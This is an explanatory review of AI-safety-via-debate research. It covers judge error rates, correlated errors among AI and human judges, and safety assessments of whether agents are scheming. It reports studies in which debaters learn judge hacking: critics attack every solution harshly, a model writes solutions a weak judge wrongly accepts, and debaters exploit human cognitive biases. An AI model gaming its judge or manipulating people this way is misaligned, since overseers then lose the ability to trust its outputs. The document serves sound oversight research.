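There are two exceptions, both from Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). The first covers arguments whose conclusion stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. An AI system commits to all its answers with a cryptographic code, and the checker then verifies a random sample of them. If more than 2% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, 149 checks catch a false conclusion at least 95% of the time, without needing an opponent. Chen and colleagues think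 it natural to require conclusions based on human judgement to survive a few wrong answers, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of a low F in which every answer has the same weight.

The second exception is a black box whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The checker then needs only one question. A database can be put into this form, so the method could verify that an AI system had looked up thousands of caffeine trials correctly, but not that it had judged them well.

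A trusted AI model acting as judge is less of a black box, because its owner knows all its parameters. In principle, an AI system could give a short cryptographic proof that the trusted model would accept all the leaves, without anyone running the model on them. The leaves could still be wrong if the model misjudged them.

### When the judge is wrong 1% of the time

Li and colleagues' theorem does not account for judging errors. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, includes them. It assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally common on true and false answers, and that the opponent draws steps as the protocol prescribes.

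If the main claim is true and the debater honest, the judge rules against it only by mistake, with probability e. If the claim is false, the judge rules against the debater with a probability as low as

e + (1 − 2e)/Fᵈ.

With F = 4, d = 5 and e = 1%, the judge rules against an honest debater in 1% of runs and against a dishonest one in about 1.1%. False alarms are about ten times as common as runs that reach a lie, which happen once in 1,024 runs on average. A single loss can no longer disqualify a debater, because an honest one would almost certainly lose at least once in 3,070 runs. The designer has to count losses and decide whether there are too many.

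| Judge's error rate | Honest debater loses | Dishonest debater loses, at least | Runs needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.10% of runs | 3,070 |
| 0.1% | 0.10% of runs | 0.20% of runs | 16,000 |
| 1% | 1.00% of runs | 1.10% of runs | 122,000 |
| 10% | 10.00% of runs | 10.08% of runs | 1.6 million |

The first row allows a 5% chance of missing a lie, and the others allow a 5% chance of error either way. Once e is well above 1/Fᵈ, the number of runs is roughly 11 × e × F²ᵈ. The exponent is 2d rather than d because detecting a gap half as large between two rates takes four times as many runs. If e is 1% and each verdict takes one minute, the judge would work for about a year.

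The designer also has to know e almost exactly. The two rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an honest debater whose leaves are slightly harder than usual would look dishonest. Measuring an e of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 152,000 test judgements with known answers. At the pace of the people who labelled the competition proofs, preparing the test would take about 40,000 hours.

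Asking several judges at each leaf takes far fewer verdicts overall. If five people judge each leaf independently and each has an e of 1%, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 leaves. A single loss can then disqualify the debater again. An honest debater has a 97% chance of getting through all 3,070 runs, which take about 15,000 verdicts in total instead of 122,000. If each judge has an e of 10%, about the same reliability takes 17 judges per leaf and about 52,000 verdicts. This method fails if the judges make the same mistakes.

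A shallower tree helps even more. If the tree has two levels instead of five, with F = 4 and a single judge whose e is 1%, about 92 runs are enough. A designer should therefore prefer a few levels with many steps each, and steps whose answers nearly all agree.

### Sound arguments that the limit excludes

A limit on F also excludes some correct arguments. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption, the claim is true, but an honest debater who says so loses at once because F is 50.

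The debater can do better by lying. It can say that only 33 papers support the assumption and conclude that the claim is false. That takes 17 false answers, but F is only 3.9, so the argument passes the sensitivity check. If the judge rules on the papers directly, one draw catches the lie 26% of the time, so the debater wins 74% of the time. The debater could also reach the right conclusion dishonestly by saying that 66 papers support the assumption. Li and colleagues guarantee honest debaters a win only when a sufficiently tolerant argument exists, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case. But anyone who trains AI systems this way will encounter close questions, and the rules reward debaters for making them look one-sided. It would help to let debaters decline to answer and to use enough runs that lying is no longer worthwhile. In this example, 11 runs would catch either lie at least 95%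 of the time.

We have good reasons to be suspicious of fragile arguments. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years. One is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result depended on one chain of timing equipment, and a badly connected optical cable was a main cause of the error. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recommended in 1868 that reasoning be less like a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link, and more like a cable made of many slender fibres.

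But the four-colour theorem is true, and some true claims can be supported only by chains. Before a demolition, someone has to establish that every room in the building is empty. With 200 rooms, F is 200, and showing that most of them are empty is not enough. Many safety claims have this form, such as the claim that no part of a program sends private data to a stranger. The opposite claim is easy to establish, since it takes only one occupied room or one leaking function. A judge who limits F will therefore accept many arguments that something is dangerous and exclude many that it is safe. For claims like these, the judge has to check everything, or someone has to find evidence about the whole, such as a heat scan of the building.

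Moral arguments also vary in how well they survive small errors. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights constrain what anyone may do, whatever good would come of violating them. An act is then permissible only if it violates nobody's rights, so an argument for permitting it has to hold for every person affected. If Ross is right that considerations have to be weighed against each other, a mistake about one of them may not matter, provided the others clearly favour one side. On either view, a small error can change the answer to a close moral question.

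Letting several moral theories vote makes a moral argument more tolerant of errors by reducing F, but the argument may then fail the test of sufficiency. If one theory is correct and the others are wrong, the majority can be wrong even when the judge applies every theory perfectly. A vote makes sense only if the theories are different, imperfect guides to the same answer.

How much ordinary reasoning can be put into an error-tolerant form is an open question. In computing, threshold theorems show how to make a calculation reliable despite errors in its parts, if the error rate is low enough. AISI asks whether something similar holds for arguments in natural language. Intentional mistakes are likely to do more damage than accidental ones, and AISI suspects that a weaker condition than stability would be enough to prevent the intentional ones, but nobody has yet turned that idea into a theorem.

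### The coffee argument in a tolerant form

In the original coffee tree, Fᵈ is 3² = 9, equal to the number of leaves. Lowering the probability of every leaf from 100% to 90% would lower the probability of the conclusion by 61 percentage points.

Adding more evidence to each leaf would help, but testing claims A and B together is simpler. They form a chain in which the subsidy raises caffeine intake and caffeine improves learning. The university can test this chain by selling half-price coffee to some students in an exam season and comparing their marks with those of other students. If marks rise, it no longer matters whether the extra coffee replaced energy drinks. The new version of the example, with made-up details, has two claims that must both hold.

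| Claim | Leaves | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half-price coffee improves exam results | In each of nine faculties, marks rose by at least two in 100 compared with students who paid full price | Most must hold |
| The benefit outweighs the lost sleep and the cost | Each of nine representatives of students and staff, having seen the results and the budget, judges that it does | Most must hold |

If all 18 leaves are true, overturning the conclusion takes five false answers under one claim, and F for the whole argument is 18/5 = 3.6. If the errors are independent, lowering every leaf's probability to 90% now lowers the conclusion's by only 0.2 percentage points. A judge who reads all the leaves with an e of 10% accepts the subsidy 99.8% of the time, compared with 39% for the original tree.

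These figures depend on clear majorities. If seven faculties and six representatives are in favour, F rises to 5.3. With only five of each, F is 10, which is worse than in the original tree. The new rule is also less strict with false claims that nearly succeed. If marks rose in only four faculties and all the representatives are in favour, the same judge wrongly accepts the subsidy 29% of the time, compared with 4% for a claim with one false leaf under the original rule.

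The second claim has also changed meaning. Each representative now weighs unfairness against everything else, so unfairness alone no longer defeats the subsidy, but five representatives who drink coffee can outvote four who don't.

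## Guarding against errors that many judgements share

The new coffee argument uses a vote of nine faculties, so it can still be right if the result in any one of them is misleading. But suppose the half-price coffee went to students who signed up for it. Keen students are probably more likely to sign up, and they tend to get better marks anyway. The coffee group could then do better in every faculty even if coffee made no difference, and all nine votes would be wrong.

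A panel of judges has the same weakness. Voting removes mistakes only to the extent that the judges make different ones.

### Independent supporting evidence

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out what evidence a majority vote needs in order to make an argument stable. For every question on which the argument needs a judgement, there must be s other questions that bear on it. The judge's answer to each of these must match the correct answer to the original question with probability at least

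1 − ε/(4n),

given the answers to all the others. Here n is the length of the main question, and ε is the size of error that the argument has to tolerate. If ε is 10% and n is 1,000, each answer may be wrong at most once in 40,000 times. They chose this strict limit for convenience, and a probability of two thirds would also work with more pieces of evidence.

The hard part is the condition "given the answers to all the others". If you learned that eight of the nine faculty results were misleading, you would expect the ninth to be misleading too, because the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the whole trial. If the results were independent, learning about eight of them would not change what you expected of the ninth.

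The protocol can't check this condition, because the judge says yes to all nine pieces of evidence whether they are nine separate reasons or the same reason repeated nine times. Someone has to know how the evidence came about, for example that one office recruited all the students. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could also argue about this, but leave open how the judge would decide, in general, whether doubts about one piece are related to doubts about another.

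Prover–estimator debate is normally safe even without stable arguments, but when a designer creates stability by voting, safety depends on whether the evidence is independent. Voting replaces the original question with a question about the vote. If the evidence isn't independent, the two questions can have different answers, and the debate will reward the wrong one even if both debaters play perfectly.

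### One assumption under many pieces of evidence

Suppose every piece of evidence for a step rests on the same assumption, which is false with probability c, and all the pieces are wrong when it is false. Let M be the chance that the majority is wrong when the assumption is true. The majority is then wrong with probability

c + (1 − c) × M.

More evidence of the same kind reduces M, the chance that independent errors make the majority wrong, but not c, the chance of an error that every piece shares. If c is 1% and each of 11 pieces is otherwise wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 1.03% of the time. With a million pieces, it would still be wrong 1% of the time.

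If an argument has 100 such steps, each with its own unrelated assumption, there is a 63% chance that at least one assumption is false. This is also the chance that a judge who errs independently on 1% of steps makes at least one error. If all 100 steps rest on the same assumption, the chance that any of them fails this way is only 1%, but if one fails, they all do. Comparing the steps with each other would not reveal the problem, because they would all be consistent.

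A designer can reduce c by mixing different kinds of evidence. The university could combine its faculty results with a laboratory study of caffeine and memory and a trial elsewhere that assigned the cheap coffee by lot. A flaw in how one office recruited students would then affect only part of the evidence.

### How many independent pieces the evidence is worth

Evidence can also overlap partially. Suppose each pair of m pieces has a correlation of r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average of all m pieces is then (1 + (m − 1)r)/m times the variance of a single piece. For independent pieces, it would be 1/m times. The m pieces are therefore worth

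m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. As m grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Pieces of evidence | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. Such a small correlation is also hard to detect. With only two judges, it would take nearly 40,000 questions to distinguish it from chance.

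The effective number describes how noisy an average is, and it can badly understate how often a majority fails. In the example with the 1% assumption, each piece is wrong 10.9% of the time and the correlation between two pieces is about 0.08, so the formula makes 100 pieces worth about 11 independent ones. A majority of 11 independent pieces with that error rate would be wrong about 0.05% of the time, but the majority of these 100 is wrong 1% of the time, about twenty times as often. A designer therefore shouldn't estimate a majority's error rate by looking up the effective number in a table of panel sizes.

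### AI judges that make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a judge does with a step in an argument. For each question, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

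The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The best single model did as well as the panel on these questions and better on two other sets.

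More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. Even methods that could use the right answers closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one whose members err independently. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9% of the time.

On the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the questions. That comparison favours people, because the measure counts the majority human answer as correct even when most people share a misunderstanding.

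A panel of the best available models may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

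Adding a different kind of AI judge is not enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, make correlated errors. The judges may share habits from training or may all read the instructions too literally. The data could not separate these explanations.

These results weaken the case for using panels to protect a debate from judging errors. Eleven independent judges, each with a 10% error rate, would almost never be wrong together, but eleven AI judges as similar as Kohli's would give little more protection than two independent ones.

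### People who trust the AI system

People can make the same mistakes because they have all seen the same answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in two experiments with difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first, 192 people answered questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. A second group that also saw AI-written arguments for both answers was right 73% of the time, which is not clearly different from the model alone.

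In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They first saw an answer from GPT-4 and a warning that its answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The guidelines didn't help. People with the guidelines were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 without any research would have scored 75%.

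People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it and had taken this as support. But their research was often unlikely to uncover a mistake, so finding nothing wasn't a good reason to trust the answer more. Experts who looked at the guidelines for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research would help a layperson find the right answer.

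If all 106 people on a panel defer to the same AI system, their verdicts amount to a single vote, and averaging them won't remove the system's errors. It would help to have judges record a verdict before they learn which answer the system picks, although they may guess it.

The experiments used laypeople and models that are now old, and neither included a debate in which each side could reply to the other. Recchia and colleagues stress that one can conclude little from their results about stronger methods of oversight. An honest opponent in a debate could supply the evidence against the answer that these participants failed to find.

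### Debates written to exploit a bias

An opponent also creates new opportunities for persuasion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-generated debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The study used 68 debates about four stories with known solutions. In 64 of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit one of four known biases. That side accused the culprit as often as it accused an innocent person, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

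The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matter.

A shift of this size can do more damage to a panel than to a single judge, because a majority vote averages out random differences between people but not a bias they share. Suppose 54.3% of people would pick the right suspect after an ordinary debate, and manipulation lowers this to 45.7%. The chance that a majority of 101 independent voters is right then falls from 81% to 19%.

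Participants who could tell which side had used the manipulation chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% of participants correctly identified that side. Warning judges about biases may therefore help, if they can learn to spot them.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may only reflect which stories were easier. A designer can still guard against a possible order effect by showing half of the judges the debate in the opposite order.

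These results probably overstate how often such manipulation would work, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which it had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also told the debaters which style to use, so their experiment can't show whether debaters would learn such styles on their own.

### Debaters that learn what fools the judge

Training experiments with AI judges suggest that they would. When debaters learn to win by exploiting a judge's mistakes, researchers call it judge hacking.

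In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported early results from training debaters on competition mathematics. One debater proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and a much weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The proposed solutions became more accurate, and with the weak judge they improved more than without a critic. But in the version with two exchanges, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh terms, and the judge began to reject correct ones. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

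The rules gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, so it had no reason to admit that a solution was right. The proposer still improved, presumably because a correct solution remained its best chance of winning.

These results came from one training run per version. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes as another limitation that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training. The researchers had limited how much the debaters could reason, which left room for improvement.

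That paper, from Google DeepMind, reports a more encouraging experiment with harder problems. Researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed high. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

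The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because when the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop the training there.

The reward for each solution was the average of eight votes from the judge. Averaging made the reward less noisy, but the model trained without a critic still exploited the judge, because eight votes from one judge share its systematic errors.

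The critic also hacked the judge at first. In early attempts without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also prevented it from explaining complicated mistakes. The researchers think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. Guan and Hou saw a related problem in prover–estimator debate, where some agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

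### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Mistakes can spread even when nobody exploits them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how many wrong answers debaters give while they learn what the judge will accept. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer and argue about it. They then see the judge's verdict but never learn the correct answer.

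Let d be the number of wrong answers that the best possible strategy may give in the worst case when the judge never errs. Suppose the judge is now wrong in k rounds. For any d, Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which every strategy gives a number of wrong answers proportional to

d × k.

They also describe a strategy for cooperating debaters that gives at most 16dk wrong answers on average.

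Learners do much better in the usual setting, where they see an answer after every question and k of these answers are wrong. They then make at most about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 140 mistakes when d = 10 and k = 100, compared with about 1,000 in the worst debates. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, the ordinary learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1%, but the debaters' may stay several times higher however long they train.

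One of their examples helps explain the difference. The correct answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, and the debaters have to find out which. They can argue about each question in four ways. Three lead the judge to the correct answer and one to the wrong answer, but the debaters can't tell which is which. If the judge always follows this pattern, debaters can learn with fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however many rounds they play.

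Now suppose that in a third of the rounds, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters say. The chance of a correct verdict is then

⅔ × ¾ = ½.

The verdicts are now no more informative than coin tosses. Over 3k rounds, the judge makes about k extra mistakes, and the debaters, who can only guess, give about 1.5k wrong answers. A verdict depends on the arguments as well as the answer, so the debaters can't be sure whether the judge rejected the answer or the arguments.

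These are worst cases, and real training may be far from them. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the debaters learned even though the judge made many mistakes. But the theory gives designers a reason to measure the accuracy of trained debaters directly, on questions with known answers, instead of assuming it will match the judge's.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a defence against systematic errors. The judge may be wrong on some small fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which. The opponent may therefore choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. The debater can then win only with an argument that still holds under every such set of errors.

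If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, the debater wins exactly when such an argument exists. This protects against errors that occur together, because the opponent chooses the most damaging combination.

For example, suppose we count only the leaves of a single argument and let the opponent overrule 20% of them. The original coffee tree has nine leaves, so the opponent may overrule one, and the argument fails because every leaf must hold. The new version has 18 leaves, so the opponent may overrule three. If all 18 are true, the argument survives, because the opponent would need to overrule five leaves under one claim to defeat it.

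In the actual proposal, the fraction applies to a much larger collection of questions, and a full list of the ones the opponent rejects would be too long to write down. Instead, the system saves a copy of the opponent before the debate, as in cross-examination. Anyone can ask the copy whether it rejects a given question, and the system resets it after each answer. To check that it doesn't reject too many, the designer draws questions at random and counts the rejections. This takes little work because it doesn't require correct answers. But the copy has to work out its strategy before the debate begins, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

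The designer also has to decide whether to measure the fraction over the questions people ordinarily answer or the questions trained debaters put to the judge. These may be very different, since most debate questions could come from, say, the 1% of ordinary questions that people get wrong. In that case, if the opponent may overrule the judge on 1% of debate questions, most of the judge's mistakes will stand, but if it may do so on 1% of ordinary questions, it can overrule nearly everything the judge says in a debate, and true claims will lose along with false ones.

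A commenter raised a similar worry about single claims. The questions that matter to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all the questions anyone could ask, so the opponent could overrule the answers to all of them. The 18 leaves about coffee at one university would fit within 1% of the questions people ordinarily answer. The rule needs a collection of questions narrow enough to prevent this, but broad enough that the judge's error rate on it is meaningful.

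It is also hard to know what fraction to allow. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure it when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested giving some questions to teams with more expertise and more time, then comparing their answers with the judge's. This works only if the teams don't repeat the judge's mistakes. A larger team of nineteenth-century physicists, for example, would probably have shared the mistaken belief that light travels through the aether. If the teams repeat half of the judge's mistakes and make no others, a measured error rate of 4% means a true rate of 8%.

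Irving also suggested raising the fraction until debate stops being useful for the task, then lowering it slightly. This finds the largest fraction at which debate is still useful, but that may be smaller than the fraction of questions the judge gets wrong. He wasn't enthusiastic about this option.

### Correct findings and an overconfident conclusion

Shared errors can mislead even if the judge is right about every piece of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this in their criticism of a plan for researching whether the next generation of AI agents is safe. Under the plan, AI agents produce many studies, and people or agents combine them into an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

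Ten papers might each provide evidence against scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and then the risk is much higher than it looks.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to find nothing worrying if the agent isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of finding nothing if the agent is. Ten independent papers that find nothing lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case they would all find nothing whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

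Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the research, because the agents may share weights and training data and can produce more studies than anyone can compare. Some dependencies also don't show up when pieces are compared two at a time. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three recorded facts (the first result, the second result and whether they match) are independent, but together they determine the third. The formula for the effective number of pieces uses only correlations between pairs, so it would count three independent pieces when there are only two.

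They conclude that existing oversight methods don't combine correlated evidence well enough for a safety assessment. There are several reasons to think this is too pessimistic.

Debate can account for dependence between steps. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator states how the steps under a claim depend on each other. A designer can also make a known shared assumption a separate step. For example, if ten papers all rely on one theory of AI behaviour, the argument can include "the theory is right" as a step with a probability of 90%, which makes it clear that the papers aren't ten independent reasons. An opponent also has a strong incentive to find such an assumption, since disputing it undermines all ten papers at once. None of this helps if the debaters and the judge all take the assumption for granted.

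Ignoring correlation can also make people too cautious. A claim that needs every finding to hold is more likely to be true if all the doubt comes from one shared assumption than if the doubts are independent. Overconfidence is a danger mainly when many findings support the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough to support it.

Scientists already combine correlated evidence, and their fields often make progress despite shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that scientists correct their mistakes through repeated attempts. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

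Some partial remedies for shared errors have been proposed. Engineers who write safety cases can use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. These help with dependencies someone has noticed. An assessment could also rest on a few key papers, which makes the dependencies easier to trace but requires trust in whoever selected the papers. A more ambitious idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score them by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. If the original research shares a false assumption, though, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

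Researchers can at least test how well AI agents combine such evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking agents to predict sets of related events whose outcomes are already known. An agent that treats related events as independent would be too confident, and comparing its predictions with the outcomes would reveal this.
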